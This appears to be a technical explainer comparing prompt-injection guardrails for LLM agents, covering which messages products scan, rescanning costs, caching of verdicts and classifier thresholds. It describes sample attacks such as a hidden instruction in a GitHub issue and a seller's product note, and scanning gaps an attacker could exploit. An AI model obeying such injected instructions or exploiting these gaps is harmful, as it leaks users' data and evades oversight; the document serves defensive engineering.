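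Developers can fill part of this gap with ApplyGuardrail, an AWS operation that lets their own code send text to a guardrail. In *Securing AI agents*, a post for the monitoring company Datadog, Matsuzaki used it with Bedrock Agents, a service in which AWS runs the loop of model and tool calls. Bedrock Agents gives the developer's code only the parameters of the current tool call. The code can search the tool's output for an injection but can't check whether anything in the conversation justified the call.

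Matsuzaki's test attack was a GitHub issue with a hidden instruction to fetch a secret. The user had asked only for a summary. ApplyGuardrail detected the secret when the second tool returned it, after the model had followed the instruction. Datadog's guardrail, which ran in a loop the developer controlled, received the whole conversation and flagged the issue text, the call that requested the secret, the secret and the final answer. Its six checks took about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds each, adding more than 10 seconds to a single request. One attack in a vendor's demonstration can't show which product detects more, but a developer can confirm from the code what each check receives.

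The sample code also shows that tool results in Converse are sent in a message with the user role, in their own type of block. A developer who has read that Converse scans user messages could easily assume that it scans tool results too.

### Tagged documents in Microsoft Foundry

Third-party text can also arrive in the user's message, for instance when an application pastes in an email or a search result. In the classic version of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building on language models, the developer can put document tags around such text. Microsoft says this lets the guardrail check the tagged part for indirect attacks. The developer should also JSON-escape the document, replacing characters such as line breaks with codes, so that the safety system can parse it.

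Bedrock's input tags mark the user's words, whereas Microsoft's tags mark text from outside sources so that a different detector can check it. If the shop leaves out the tags, Prompt Shields can still scan the latest user message for attacks by the user, but it has no document to check for indirect attacks. Microsoft's examples place tagged documents in both user and system messages, so the shop could also tag the delivery instructions in its system prompt.

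Microsoft now says that these instructions apply only to the classic portal. In the current version, a developer chooses controls for four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. Microsoft says Prompt Shields looks for document attacks at two of these, user input and tool response. Tags may still matter at user input, because Microsoft says some controls there work only if the developer embeds documents in the prompt. It doesn't name those controls. A team that pastes documents into user messages could find out whether tags matter by planting a harmless test injection.

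Developers no longer need to tag tool responses for screening, but the feature is in preview and Microsoft restricts it to agents built in its Foundry Agent Service. Microsoft lists eight supported tools, including Azure AI Search, Azure Functions and Browser Automation, and says that controls have no effect on others. If a developer assigns a guardrail to an agent, it replaces the underlying model's guardrail and scans tool responses only if it contains a control for them. Microsoft also describes a guided set-up that chooses controls and where to apply them, based on the developer's answers about the agent.

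Foundry also has a preview feature called Spotlighting, which converts documents to base-64, an encoding that represents data as ordinary characters. This is meant to make the model treat the documents as less trustworthy than the prompts around them. The encoding makes documents longer, which raises costs and can push large ones over the input limit. Microsoft says the model sometimes mentions the encoding in its answers even when the user didn't ask about it. Spotlighting is off by default and doesn't work for agents.

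### Comparing a tool call with the user's request

A tool call can be harmful without containing any suspicious words. For example, emailing a customer's order history is fine if the customer asked for it, but it is a data leak if the instruction came from a seller's note. The call looks the same in both cases, so a detector has to compare it with the conversation.

Meta designed the first version of Prompt Guard to recognise any text that could divert an agent from its task. It produced too many false alarms because it had no information about the user's intent. Meta limited the second version to explicit jailbreak techniques and recommends AlignmentCheck for subtler diversions.

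AlignmentCheck uses a language model to compare the agent's latest action with the user's goal. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a similar check in OpenAI Guardrails, a software library for developers. Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense* describes an equivalent, the Dangerous Deviation detector, which is still in beta.

| | Dangerous Deviation | OpenAI Guardrails check | AlignmentCheck |
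|---|---|---|---|
| **What it judges** | Tool calls | Tool calls and tool results | The agent's latest action and the reasoning behind it |
| **What it trusts** | User and system messages | The user's goal, tracked through recent messages | The user's original request |
| **What it ignores** | Harmless off-topic calls, and dangerous calls the user requested | Clumsy or partial steps towards the goal, and refusals | Steps related to the goal, and unrelated actions with no apparent effect |
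| **What it returns** | The type of danger, with explanations for the user, the agent and the developer | Flagged or not, a confidence from 0 to 1, and optional evidence | An observation, a line of reasoning, and true or false |

These definitions can lead to different results for the same call. If a customer asks about the status of an order, Lakera would pass a call that looks up the order and flag one that exports customer records to an outside address. It would also pass a call that loads a branding theme, which is unrelated to the question but harmless. OpenAI's check would probably flag the branding call because it counts unrelated functions as misaligned.

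Lakera recognises only three kinds of danger: leaking data, widening access or privileges, and destroying systems or stored data. OpenAI gives the example of a weather question that leads the assistant to wire money to an unknown recipient. An unwanted payment doesn't clearly belong to any of Lakera's three kinds, so a shop whose assistant can issue refunds should test whether the detector catches unwanted ones before relying on it.

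The checks also differ in what can authorise an action. Lakera never accepts instructions in tool results or other external content as a reason for a dangerous call. That rule depends on each message having the correct role label. Lakera's advice to submit reference documents as additional user messages works well for detecting injections, but a sentence in such a document might then be mistaken for the user's permission. Any delivery instructions that the shop pastes into its system prompt could also be mistaken for permission.

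Meta excludes all tool results from AlignmentCheck's input because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the model that checks it. The protection is incomplete because the agent may repeat the injected text in its reasoning, which is part of AlignmentCheck's input. Meta therefore suggests scanning that input with Prompt Guard first.

Leaving out tool results makes some legitimate tasks harder to check. In one of Meta's test cases, the user message tells the agent to fetch its instructions through a messaging tool, so the request, an order for Halloween goods, arrives as a tool result. The application has to give AlignmentCheck that order as the user's goal, because the user message doesn't contain it. Later, a product search returns a sentence in which the "user" wants to start over and see some saved apartments, and the agent concludes that the user has changed the request.

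Meta tested six Llama models as checkers on this case, and all six flagged the agent's action. But the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, gave a search for product IDs as the reason and never mentioned the apartments. Larger models were generally better checkers. On Meta's own benchmark of diverted agents, Llama 4 Maverick caught over 83% of the diversions with a false positive rate of 2.5%. AlignmentCheck also reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants injections in the tool results of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks.

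Reading the reasoning helps partly because agents often state why they are doing something. An agent might write that it is transferring money because a website instructed it to. A checker that received only the transfer would have to infer the reason.

OpenAI's check also covers tool results, but it compares the returned data with the user's request instead of looking for instructions. For example, it flags a weather lookup that also returns the user's bank balance. In the shop's case, it might miss the seller's line about the deluxe kettle, which is at least related to a question about a kettle. It might also raise a false alarm if the customer asked only for the delivery date and the order record included her address and payment history.

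Meta and Lakera both accept some missed attacks to avoid false alarms. Meta prompts its checker to assume that an action is aligned if there is doubt. Lakera describes its settings as conservative and says that customers of its guardrails typically see a false positive rate below 0.5% after calibration, but it gives no recall for the Dangerous Deviation detector. OpenAI leaves the trade-off to the developer, who sets the confidence threshold for raising an alarm (0.7 in the sample configuration).

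Lakera's detector works only if the tool call is in the final assistant message and the request includes the conversation so far. Lakera also asks for the tool definitions, since the detector may be less accurate without them. When the detector flags a call, the result includes a sentence for the agent, such as a suggestion to ask the user to confirm the destination. Microsoft's comparable check, Task Adherence, returns a yes or no with a reason. Microsoft recommends that developers respond to a detected risk by, for example, blocking the call or passing it to a person.

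For an assistant with a few fixed jobs, a list of permitted tools can handle part of the screening without judging intent. If the shop's assistant needs only the order lookup and the returns form, Lakera's allow list will flag every call to another tool, whatever the conversation contains. The list doesn't check whether a call to a permitted tool serves the customer, so the shop would still need one of the other checks if the returns form could send a refund to the wrong account.

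### OpenAI's benchmark of its tool-call check

OpenAI tested its check on 1,486 attacks and 97 harmless samples. All of the harmless samples and 949 of the attacks came from AgentDojo, and those attacks were all in the same style. OpenAI made the other 537 attacks itself, as synthetic conversations. The number of harmless samples is probably small because AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks.

| Model doing the checking | Area under the curve | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Median time | 95th percentile time |
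|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.9865 | 0 | 1.5 s | 2.6 s |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.9794 | 0 | 1.7 s | 2.3 s |
| gpt-5 | 0.9931 | 0.58 | 4.0 s | 6.7 s |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.9536 | 0 | 5.9 s | 9.0 s |

The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless sample, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, so the model's 0.9865 looks excellent, but its recall of zero looks like complete failure.

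The small number of harmless samples explains the contradiction. One false alarm in 97 is a rate of 1.03%, which exceeds the 1% limit, so the column measures recall with no false positives. For three of the models, at least one harmless sample must have scored as high as the highest-scoring attack, so any threshold high enough to avoid flagging harmless samples also missed every attack. A single odd sample can cause this while barely changing the area under the curve. The result for gpt-5 is also less certain than it looks, because a detector with no false alarms in 97 samples could still have an actual false positive rate of about 3%.

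OpenAI also reports that the default model reaches a precision of 99.86% when it catches 95% of attacks. But 94% of the samples are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 94%. The reported figure implies about two false alarms among the 97 harmless samples, a false alarm rate of about 2%. At those rates, if one tool call in a thousand at the shop were the result of an attack, only about one alarm in 23 would be real. The 2% is a rough estimate, because two errors in 97 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 7%.

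The checks would also slow the shop's order lookup. OpenAI's check runs once before a tool call and again on the result, so at median times it would add about 3 seconds with the default model and 8 seconds with gpt-5. Microsoft estimates that a Foundry guardrail adds 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where it runs. OpenAI found that leaving out the written explanation cut the median time by 40% on average without making detection worse, and its check leaves it out by default.

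## Which messages are scanned on each call

Delays of a second or more per check add up quickly if a guardrail rechecks old messages. On the second call in the kettle conversation, the shop sends the model six messages, including two it already sent on the first call. The guardrail can scan all six or only some. The messages it scans on a given call are its scan scope, and the default scope differs a lot between products.

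### Scan scopes in the shop's conversation

The narrowest common scope is the latest user message. Microsoft documents this as the default for chat requests in the classic version of Foundry. If the developer has turned on Prompt Shields, it checks message 2 for attacks on the first call and message 6 on the second. It doesn't check the seller's note in message 5 on either call unless the shop tags the note as a document.

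Coralogix's *Guard API* describes a similar rule in the monitoring company's software library. The developer passes in the whole conversation and chooses whether to guard the latest user message or the latest assistant message. Coralogix tells developers to include tool results in the history, but neither choice guards them.

"The latest user message" needs a careful definition because Bedrock's Converse carries tool results under the user role, so the last message labelled "user" may be a database record. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, has an option that limits a Bedrock guardrail to the latest user message. According to Strands Agents' *BedrockGuardrailConfig*, the option looks for the last user message that contains text or an image, so it still finds the customer's question when tool results come after it. It then puts the question in a guardContent block so that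 the guardrail doesn't scan the other messages.

NeuralTrust's *LiteLLM*, a guide to connecting the security company's guardrail to the LiteLLM gateway, uses a slightly wider scope. Its sample code sends the guardrail the newest user message and any tool results that arrived after it. This works when the application calls the model as soon as the lookup returns. But in the kettle conversation, the customer asked her second question before the model had read the order record. Message 5 therefore comes before the newest user message, so the code skips it and the model receives the seller's note unscanned. A shop whose customers can type while a lookup is running should scan everything added since the last model call, regardless of order.

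Lakera screens the most recent exchange in the list, which it calls the last interaction. It expects the application to call the guardrail at every step, not just once per model call. The shop would submit message 2 before the model reads it, messages 3 and 4 before the lookup runs, message 5 when the order record comes back, and then message 6. Each submission includes the earlier messages as context. If the policy covers tool definitions, however, Lakera rescreens each one on every call that includes it.

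OpenRouter, which forwards requests to models from many companies, has a broad default. Its pattern-matching detector scans the text of every message, whatever the role, along with the arguments of tool calls. An administrator can restrict it to user messages with a setting called "user_only", which covers all the user messages in the history, not just the latest. If several guardrails apply to one request, the broadest scope applies. A team that chooses "user_only" for its own guardrail may therefore still get a full scan if a company-wide guardrail requires one.

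| Scan scope | Scanned before the first model call | Scanned before the second model call |
|---|---|---|
| Latest user message (Microsoft) | 2 | 6 |
| Newest user message and later tool results (NeuralTrust) | 2 | 6 |
| Last interaction, submitted at every step (Lakera) | 2 | 3 and 4, then 5, then 6 |
| All user messages (OpenRouter with "user_only") | 2 | 2, 6 |
| Every message (OpenRouter's default) | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

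(NeuralTrust checks the model's replies separately as they come back, which the table leaves out.)

The same detector can scan different messages depending on how an application calls it. Converse skips tool results, but LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* explains that LiteLLM sends text to Bedrock's guardrail through ApplyGuardrail and by default includes the entire history, tool results and all. LiteLLM can also send tool calls and tool descriptions as text, but an administrator has to turn on each one. agentgateway, another gateway that works with Bedrock's guardrail, scans the system prompt and ordinary message text by default and adds tool calls only if the administrator changes the scope.

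The "all messages" setting also leaves some content unscanned. OpenRouter's detector skips images, files, stored reasoning, and tool-call arguments sent as a JSON object instead of a string. It forwards some blocks in a model supplier's own format without inspecting them, including Anthropic's blocks for search results, documents and tool results. If the shop sent its order record in one of those blocks, the seller's note would reach the model unscanned.

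### The condition behind a narrow scope

Scanning only part of the history on each call leaves gaps unless the guardrail screened every earlier message when it first appeared and nobody has changed any of them since. Lakera relies on this, and Strands Agents describes its option as useful where earlier messages "have already been validated". A guardrail that scans the whole history on every call doesn't depend on earlier checks.

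The condition fails when messages enter the list from outside the screened conversation. The customer may have edited the history in her browser, for instance by adding a forged assistant turn, or the shop may have imported an earlier chat from another support system. Software can also insert messages. A code change proposed for Strands Agents describes memory components that follow the user's message with an assistant message containing stored information about the user. A guardrail that checks only the latest user message would skip this text, even if a customer wrote some of it weeks earlier.

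A guardrail switched on in the middle of a conversation has not checked the earlier messages. A similar problem can arise when a team follows Lakera's sensible advice to start in a mode that logs detections but always reports the request as unflagged, and to switch to enforcement later. When the team switches, open conversations may contain messages that the detector recognised as attacks but the application let through. The last-interaction rule won't screen those messages again. The shop could screen each open conversation once in full, or begin enforcement only with new conversations.

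Outages leave similar gaps. NeuralTrust's code has a setting that lets requests through uninspected when its service can't be reached. A whole-history scan would check the missed message on the next call, but with the narrower scope, the message can stay in the history unscanned for the rest of the conversation, even if the outage lasted only a few seconds.

Some tool results are never sent to a detector, as with Converse's built-in guardrail. AWS describes a way to fill this gap for agents built with Strands, in which the developer's code runs a check when a user message arrives, before a tool runs, and when the tool returns a result. A tool result such as the seller's note is then checked before the model reads it, which makes it easier to justify scanning fewer messages on later calls.

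The last way to break the condition is to update the detector. If Monday's detector missed the instruction in the seller's note and Tuesday's would catch it, a guardrail that scans only new messages will still miss it, because it won't rescan the note. This matters little in a ten-minute chat about a kettle but more in a support case, which can stay open for days.

Developers can easily end up scanning only part of a chat history without choosing to. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a report by abhisekmazumdar about the website-building software Drupal, describes two guardrail plugins that receive the whole chat history but inspect only its final message. One looks for text patterns and the other restricts the conversation to chosen topics. In the report's example, a user first asks something that the guardrail should catch, then sends a harmless follow-up. The plugin evaluates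 only the follow-up and passes the request.

The plugin should have caught the first message in the example when the user sent it, because it was the last one in the list at that point. The example becomes a bypass if the plugin wasn't running then, or if it blocked the message but the application kept it in the history. In the second case, the follow-up passes the scan and the blocked message reaches the model with it.

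abhisekmazumdar proposes either a new plugin that checks every user message or an optional setting on the existing ones. Both would close the gap for things the user typed. Neither would cover an instruction in an older tool result, because the proposal selects messages by the user role.

### What rescanning costs

Suppose a conversation takes 20 model calls, each adding one 200-token message. A guardrail that scans only the new message reads 200 tokens per call, or 4,000 in total. One that rescans the history reads 200 tokens on the first call, 400 on the second, and 4,000 on the twentieth, which adds up to 42,000. For $N$ calls that each add $L$ tokens, the totals are

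$$T_{\text{new}} = LN \qquad\qquad T_{\text{all}} = L(1 + 2 + \dots + N) = \frac{LN(N+1)}{2}$$

If each call adds the same amount of text, rescanning the full history every time reads $(N+1)/2$ times as much text over $N$ calls as scanning only the new messages. Over 20 calls, that is 10.5 times as much. This ratio grows as the conversation continues.

| Calls | Tokens read, new messages only | Tokens read, whole history |
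|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 42,000 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 255,000 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 4,020,000 |

The shop's customers will rarely get past the second row. Agents that call a tool at every step can go much further, and their tool results are often far longer than 200 tokens. NeuralTrust warns that an agent's history routinely contains hundreds of kilobytes of text and advises developers to measure delays with a realistic history instead of a one-line prompt.

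The formula leaves out text that is present from the start. If the scope includes a system prompt of $S$ tokens, rescanning it over $N$ calls adds $SN$ tokens. A 3,000-token prompt adds 60,000 tokens over 20 calls, which is more than the conversation itself. Tool definitions add tokens in the same way if the guardrail checks them on every call.

The delay and expense of scanning more messages depend on the detector. OpenRouter runs its patterns locally before forwarding the request, at no charge and with little delay, so scanning many messages by default is practical. That default is harder to justify when the detector is itself a language model or a service that bills by the amount of text. Lakera splits long text into chunks and processes them in parallel to limit the delay, but the total amount of text to process still grows with each message scanned.

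Rescanning also fills the log with repeated alarms. According to the developer blog Aion0, a 50-turn conversation involves 1,275 message scans, only 50 of them on new messages, and the duplicate alerts overwhelm security teams. If a detector that only logs its findings flags the customer's first question, the same alarm can appear on all 20 calls. A team estimating precision from the log should count distinct messages. Otherwise, one long conversation with a single false alarm could affect the estimate more than many short ones.

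### Stuck conversations

When a guardrail blocks requests, scanning the whole history can turn one false positive into repeated refusals. Suppose a customer who bought a kettle writes to the shop, "Please ignore my previous instructions about delivery and leave it with a neighbour." A pattern-based detector could easily mistake this for an injection, and the guardrail would then refuse the request. But the shop's application has already added the message to the history, so the next call would scan it again and could be refused too.

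When the customer apologises and rephrases, the application sends her new message along with the old one, and the guardrail flags the old one and blocks the request again. Nothing she types can help, because the flagged text is in the earlier message. According to NeuralTrust's documentation, one flagged string blocks every later request in the session under its full-history setting.

A false positive rate that would be tolerable for single messages becomes more serious when each call scans the whole history. At a rate of 0.5% per message, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 messages is $1 - 0.995^{20}$, or about 9.5%, if the errors are independent. A customer would only have to rephrase one message under a narrow scope, but if the whole history is scanned and the blocked message can't be cleared, nearly one in ten such conversations would get stuck.

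Lakera scans only the last interaction, partly so that it raises an alarm while the application can still act, before a tool runs or a reply reaches the user, and doesn't repeat the alarm on every later call. The rule works only if the application does act. If the application refuses the request but leaves the message in the history, Lakera won't flag it again, and the message will reach the model on the next call. A narrow scope on its own therefore lets the conversation continue by letting the blocked text through. This is harmless if the alarm was false, but if it was real, the attacker only has to send a polite second message to get the injected instructions to the model.

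The safer remedy is to change the stored history. By default, when a Bedrock guardrail intervenes, Strands Agents overwrites the user's input with a short notice that it has been redacted, so that follow-up questions aren't blocked too. Developers can change the notice's wording. Strands can also overwrite the model's output, but this is off by default.

Replacing a message removes its original wording from the conversation, so a team that wants to review blocked messages needs a separate copy. If the alarm was false, the customer also has to repeat her delivery request. Deleting the message saves a few tokens but can leave a reply without its question. Deleting a tool result is worse, since a model's API may reject a tool call that has no result.

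The software also has to replace the right message. The Strands redaction code assumed that the last message in the list was the user's, but the memory component had added its own message after the user's message. Strands therefore redacted the stored information about the user and left the offending input in place. The proposed change corrects this by searching backwards for the last message with the user role.

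That still wouldn't help if the alarm came from an older message, such as one in an imported chat. Overwriting the customer's newest question would leave the flagged message in the history, and the next call would fail too. A guardrail that reports where it found the attack avoids this problem. Lakera's detailed response gives the position of the message for each detection, so the application can replace only that message.

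The replacement must also be saved, because the blocked text will return if the application reloads an old copy of the conversation. For production systems that handle sensitive content, Strands Agents recommends saving the history after each message so that redactions are stored immediately. In the shop's original set-up, the browser keeps the history, so the server can't assume the blocked message is gone from the customer's copy. The server would have to remove it again on every call or, preferably, start keeping the history itself.

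### Storing verdicts

A guardrail can avoid most of the computation of rescanning by storing a hash of each piece of text it checks. On later calls, it skips any text whose hash it already has. Edited text has a new hash, so the guardrail scans it even if it is in an old message.

LiteLLM can skip text that has already passed a scan, but only for Bedrock guardrails that only block. The setting is off by default and requires the application to send the same session ID with every call in a conversation. On the first call, LiteLLM sends all the selected text to Bedrock. If the text passes, LiteLLM stores a SHA-256 hash of each segment under the guardrail's name and the session ID, for 24 hours by default. Later calls send Bedrock only new or edited text, while the model still receives the whole history. In the kettle conversation, the second call would skip messages 1 and 2 and scan the assistant's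 reply, the order record and the new question.

When LiteLLM has no session ID, or no stored hashes for a session, it scans every message. This covers imported histories and conversations where a guardrail is switched on partway through. Losing the stored hashes therefore adds expense but doesn't reduce coverage. LiteLLM doesn't skip previously scanned messages for guardrails that mask text, because they have to reapply the mask each time the history arrives.

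*Dedup Layers*, from lumen-argus, describes a proxy that skips text whose hash it has stored. If it stored the hash of a blocked message, the same message would pass without a scan when the user tried again. The proxy therefore saves hashes immediately only if it doesn't block the request. After a block, it waits until it has removed the offending text. The proxy also saves the hashes of messages that raised an alert but went through, so a stored hash doesn't prove that the text was harmless.

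Stored results also need to expire when the detector changes. KoreShield's *Caching*, a guide from a small security vendor, recommends including the account and policy version in the key along with the hash. LiteLLM describes its key as the guardrail's name and session ID and doesn't mention a version. If an administrator tightens a guardrail but keeps its name, text that passed under the old settings might go unscanned until its hash expires.

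The following pseudocode combines these ideas. It is an illustration and not the code of any of these products.

```
DETECTOR = "version 7"    # change when the detector or its policy changes

function screen(conversation, messages):
    for each message m in messages:
        if m.role is "system":
            continue
        key = (conversation, SHA256(encode(m.role, m.content)))
        record = store.get(key)
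        if record is missing or record.detector != DETECTOR:
            verdict = detect(m.role, m.content)
            record = {verdict: verdict, detector: DETECTOR}
            store.put(key, record)
        if record.verdict is "attack":
            return "block", position of m
    return "allow"
```

The content here includes the arguments of any tool call, and "encode" joins it to the role in a fixed format. Because the role is included, the code scans a sentence again if it moves from a tool result to a user message, where a different standard may apply. The code skips system messages on the assumption that the shop's developers wrote them in full.

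On the first call in the kettle conversation, the function scans message 2. On the second, it looks up the stored verdict for message 2 and scans messages 3 to 6. If the detector marks the seller's note, the function returns position 5, and the shop can replace the note and try again. The edited order record has a new hash, so the function scans it too. If the shop left the note in place, the stored verdict would block every later call without another scan, and the conversation would be stuck as before.

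After a detector update, the next call in each open conversation scans the whole history once. The shop should expect a burst of extra work then, especially if it has many long conversations open.

Because the function checks each message separately, it misses attacks that are visible only across several turns. LiteLLM recommends full scans for policies that need to evaluate new text together with earlier messages. A verdict can also become outdated even if the text and the detector stay the same. In Kariyappa and Suh's example, the email becomes an implied instruction once the user asks for a reply instead of a summary, but its hash doesn't change, so the function would reuse the first verdict.

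The function also can't detect that someone has deleted or reordered messages, since each remaining message still matches its stored hash. It doesn't cover tool definitions either, which are sent outside the message list, so the shop would have to hash and check those separately.

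## How a detector judges the text of a message

The pseudocode leaves the judgement to one function, "detect". The three main ways to write it are to match the text against known phrases, run it through a small trained classifier, or ask a language model for a score. In the shop example, these methods can wrongly flag the customer's harmless request to ignore her previous instructions about delivery, because it sounds like an attack. They can also miss the attack in the seller's line about the deluxe kettle, because it sounds like marketing.

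### Pattern matching on a normalised copy

OpenRouter's detector compares text with a list of regular expressions, search patterns that can match a phrase with some variation in wording. The patterns come from several sources, including a guide by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. The detector returns the name of any pattern that matches, but no score.

A language model can often read a phrase despite misspellings or unusual characters, but a pattern written for particular letters will miss it. OpenRouter therefore scans both the original and a normalised copy of each message. Normalisation undoes common disguises of spelling, lettering and encoding, so that one pattern can match both the plain and the disguised version of a phrase. It doesn't change the text sent to the model.

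Normalisation can also cause false alarms, because it makes different texts look alike. OpenRouter limits this by counting a misspelled phrase only if the corrected version exactly matches an existing pattern. Ordinary Russian, Greek or Japanese text doesn't set off the detector. But normalisation removes accents, so if a Czech customer starts a line with "Systém:", the detector reports an imitation system message, just as it would for "System:".

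A pattern matches a phrase regardless of who wrote it or why, so the detector may flag the customer's delivery request and miss the seller's polite line. But a developer can look up exactly why a message matched. If customers often use a harmless phrase that sets off the detector, the developer can add it to OpenRouter's list of allowed phrases.

In published tests, pattern matching misses most attacks. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, reports a recall of 14.1% and a precision of 99.2% for a set of 75 patterns, compared with 44.4% and 88.7% for a small classifier from Meta. The 99.2% looks wrong. The classifier's results imply that 248 of the 524 test cases were attacks, so the patterns caught about 35. No false alarms would give a precision of 100%, and one would give 97.2%. The 99.2% may come from a larger test.

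*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) puts the limit higher, at 35 to 45% of subtle indirect injections, based on tests with three public collections of attacks. Both results fit OpenRouter's advice to treat pattern screening as a filter and enforce permissions where the tools run.

### A small trained classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of a list of phrases, so it can recognise wording that nobody listed in advance. Meta released one such classifier, Prompt Guard 2, in April 2025 in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named for the approximate number of parameters, in millions, in the main network. Both build on DeBERTa, a family of small language models from Microsoft that developers often adapt to classify text. The training data combined harmless web text, prompts and instructions with known attacks, attacks Meta generated, and attacks from Meta's tests of earlier versions.

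According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the input is a plain string in no particular format. The classifier splits the string into tokens, processes them together, and produces two numbers, $z_b$ for "benign" and $z_m$ for "malicious". A standard formula turns these into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s(x) = \frac{e^{z_m}}{e^{z_b} + e^{z_m}}$$

In Meta's examples, a short greeting scores 0.001, and an explicit order to ignore previous instructions, followed by an unsafe request, scores 1.000.

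The string passed to Prompt Guard 2 doesn't include the message's role, so the model gives the same words the same score in a user message and in a tool result. Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall* shows that the application gets back a decision to allow or block, the name of the detector responsible, and a score.

Meta's model card for the larger version, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The definition doesn't consider whether the writer has the authority to override them. A customer who tells a shop to ignore her previous delivery instructions is explicitly overriding her own instructions. Flagging her message would be a false alarm for the shop, even though the classifier would arguably be applying Meta's definition correctly.

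Meta measured the following results on a private test that it built from datasets other than those used for training. Times are for 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre processor for AI work.

| Model | Area under the curve, English | Recall at a 1% false positive rate, English | Area under the curve, multilingual | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
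| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

(Meta's LlamaFirewall paper prints 0.98 for the 86M model on the English test; the table follows the model card.)

The smaller model takes about a fifth of the time but is weaker in languages other than English, because its base model has no multilingual version. A shop with many Spanish-speaking customers would probably prefer the larger one.

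Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5% between versions, while the area under the curve barely changed. As in OpenAI's benchmark of its tool-call check, a few harmless texts with high scores can greatly reduce this recall with little effect on the area.

Meta credits the improvement to the way it trained version 2. Ordinary training rewards the classifier for choosing the right label. Meta added a penalty based on a quantity called energy, which the method it adapted defines for two labels as

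$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{z_b} + e^{z_m}\right)$$

If either $z_b$ or $z_m$ is large, the energy is strongly negative. Penalising strongly negative energy on harmless training texts discourages the classifier from becoming overconfident about the examples it was trained on. Meta reports that texts resembling known attacks now reliably get the highest scores, even in unfamiliar data.

### Thresholds and long messages

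A guardrail treats a text as an attack if its score $s(x)$ is at least a threshold $t$. Meta's sample code picks the label with the larger number, which amounts to $t = 0.5$. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but lower recall. To measure recall at a 1% false positive rate, a tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of the harmless texts, then measures the share of attacks it catches.

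The shop could set its own threshold the same way, by scoring 2,000 harmless messages from its customers and choosing a threshold that only 20 of them exceed. It would have to repeat this whenever it replaced the classifier. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a DeBERTa classifier five times, changing only the random starting conditions, and chose the best threshold for each copy on validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

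A guardrail can also have two thresholds. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, normalise the user's text, match it against patterns, and then score it with a small classifier. A score above the higher threshold blocks the message, and a score between the two lets it through but flags it for a later check on the model's reply. They set the higher threshold for precision and the lower one for F1, which combines precision and recall.

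The whole framework, which also screens retrieved documents and checks replies, cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false positive rate of 4.8% and a median delay of 61 ms. The classifier's training data and the test attacks came partly from the same public benchmarks, so it might do worse on attacks from other sources.

Prompt Guard 2 has a window of 512 tokens, the most it can process at once. The seller's note fits easily, but a long web page doesn't. Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. One hostile segment is enough to make the whole text an attack, so the natural way to combine the results for segments $x_1, \dots, x_k$ is to take the highest score:

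$$s(x) = \max\left(s(x_1), \dots, s(x_k)\right)$$

If the cuts fall at fixed positions, one of them may split the very phrase that the classifier would have recognised. Overlapping the segments reduces this risk. For a text of $n$ tokens, a window of $w$ and an overlap of $o$, the number of segments is

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n - o}{w - o} \right\rceil$$

A 2,000-token page needs four segments without overlap, or five with an overlap of 64 tokens.

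Each extra segment adds a chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it will flag about 4.9% of harmless five-segment pages. A false-alarm rate measured on short prompts will therefore understate the rate on long documents, so a team that screens long documents should choose its threshold using whole documents. Splitting can also separate a suspicious sentence from the text that explains it. In a staff manual on security, the sentence introducing a sample attack as an example might fall in one segment and the attack itself in the next.

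### Why Meta narrowed what Prompt Guard looks for

Version 1 of Prompt Guard had separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. Its model card, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, includes an instruction to recommend a certain product over all others as an example of an injection. That instruction is almost the same as the seller's line about the deluxe kettle.

The sentence is suspicious in a product note, but a customer could reasonably type something similar, such as a request to recommend the quietest kettle over all the others. User messages are supposed to contain instructions. *Prompt Guard 86M*, the model's page in Microsoft's catalogue, therefore recommends checking user text only for jailbreaks but third-party content for both jailbreaks and injections, since nobody expects a web page or database record to contain anything resembling a prompt. This is a simple form of role-aware screening,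 with a stricter filter for the less trusted source.

Meta found the injection label too broad to be useful in practice. Harmless third-party text also contains requests, and version 1 had no information about the user's aim, so it raised too many false alarms.

Li and Liu (2024) found in *InjecGuard* that version 1 caught 97.1% of the attacks in their test but wrongly flagged 73.2% of the harmless texts. A shop could not have used it with customers at its default settings.

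Version 2 has only the labels "benign" and "malicious" and covers only explicit attempts to override instructions, so it may miss the seller's line even when it works as Meta intended. The shop can set a lower threshold for tool results than for user messages, but this only makes the classifier more sensitive to the kind of wording it already detects. To catch a polite recommendation that serves the seller, the shop needs a check that receives both the message and the customer's request.

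### A language model asked for a score

A detector can give a language model that request, along with written instructions about what counts as an attack. The simplest products don't do this. Cloud APIM's *Prompt injection* describes a guardrail that sends the user's messages to a separate language model and asks for a score from 0 to 100, where 0 means certainly harmless, 50 potentially an injection and 100 likely an attack. The default threshold is 90. Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025) works similarly, with a scale from 0 to 1 and a default threshold of 0.8.

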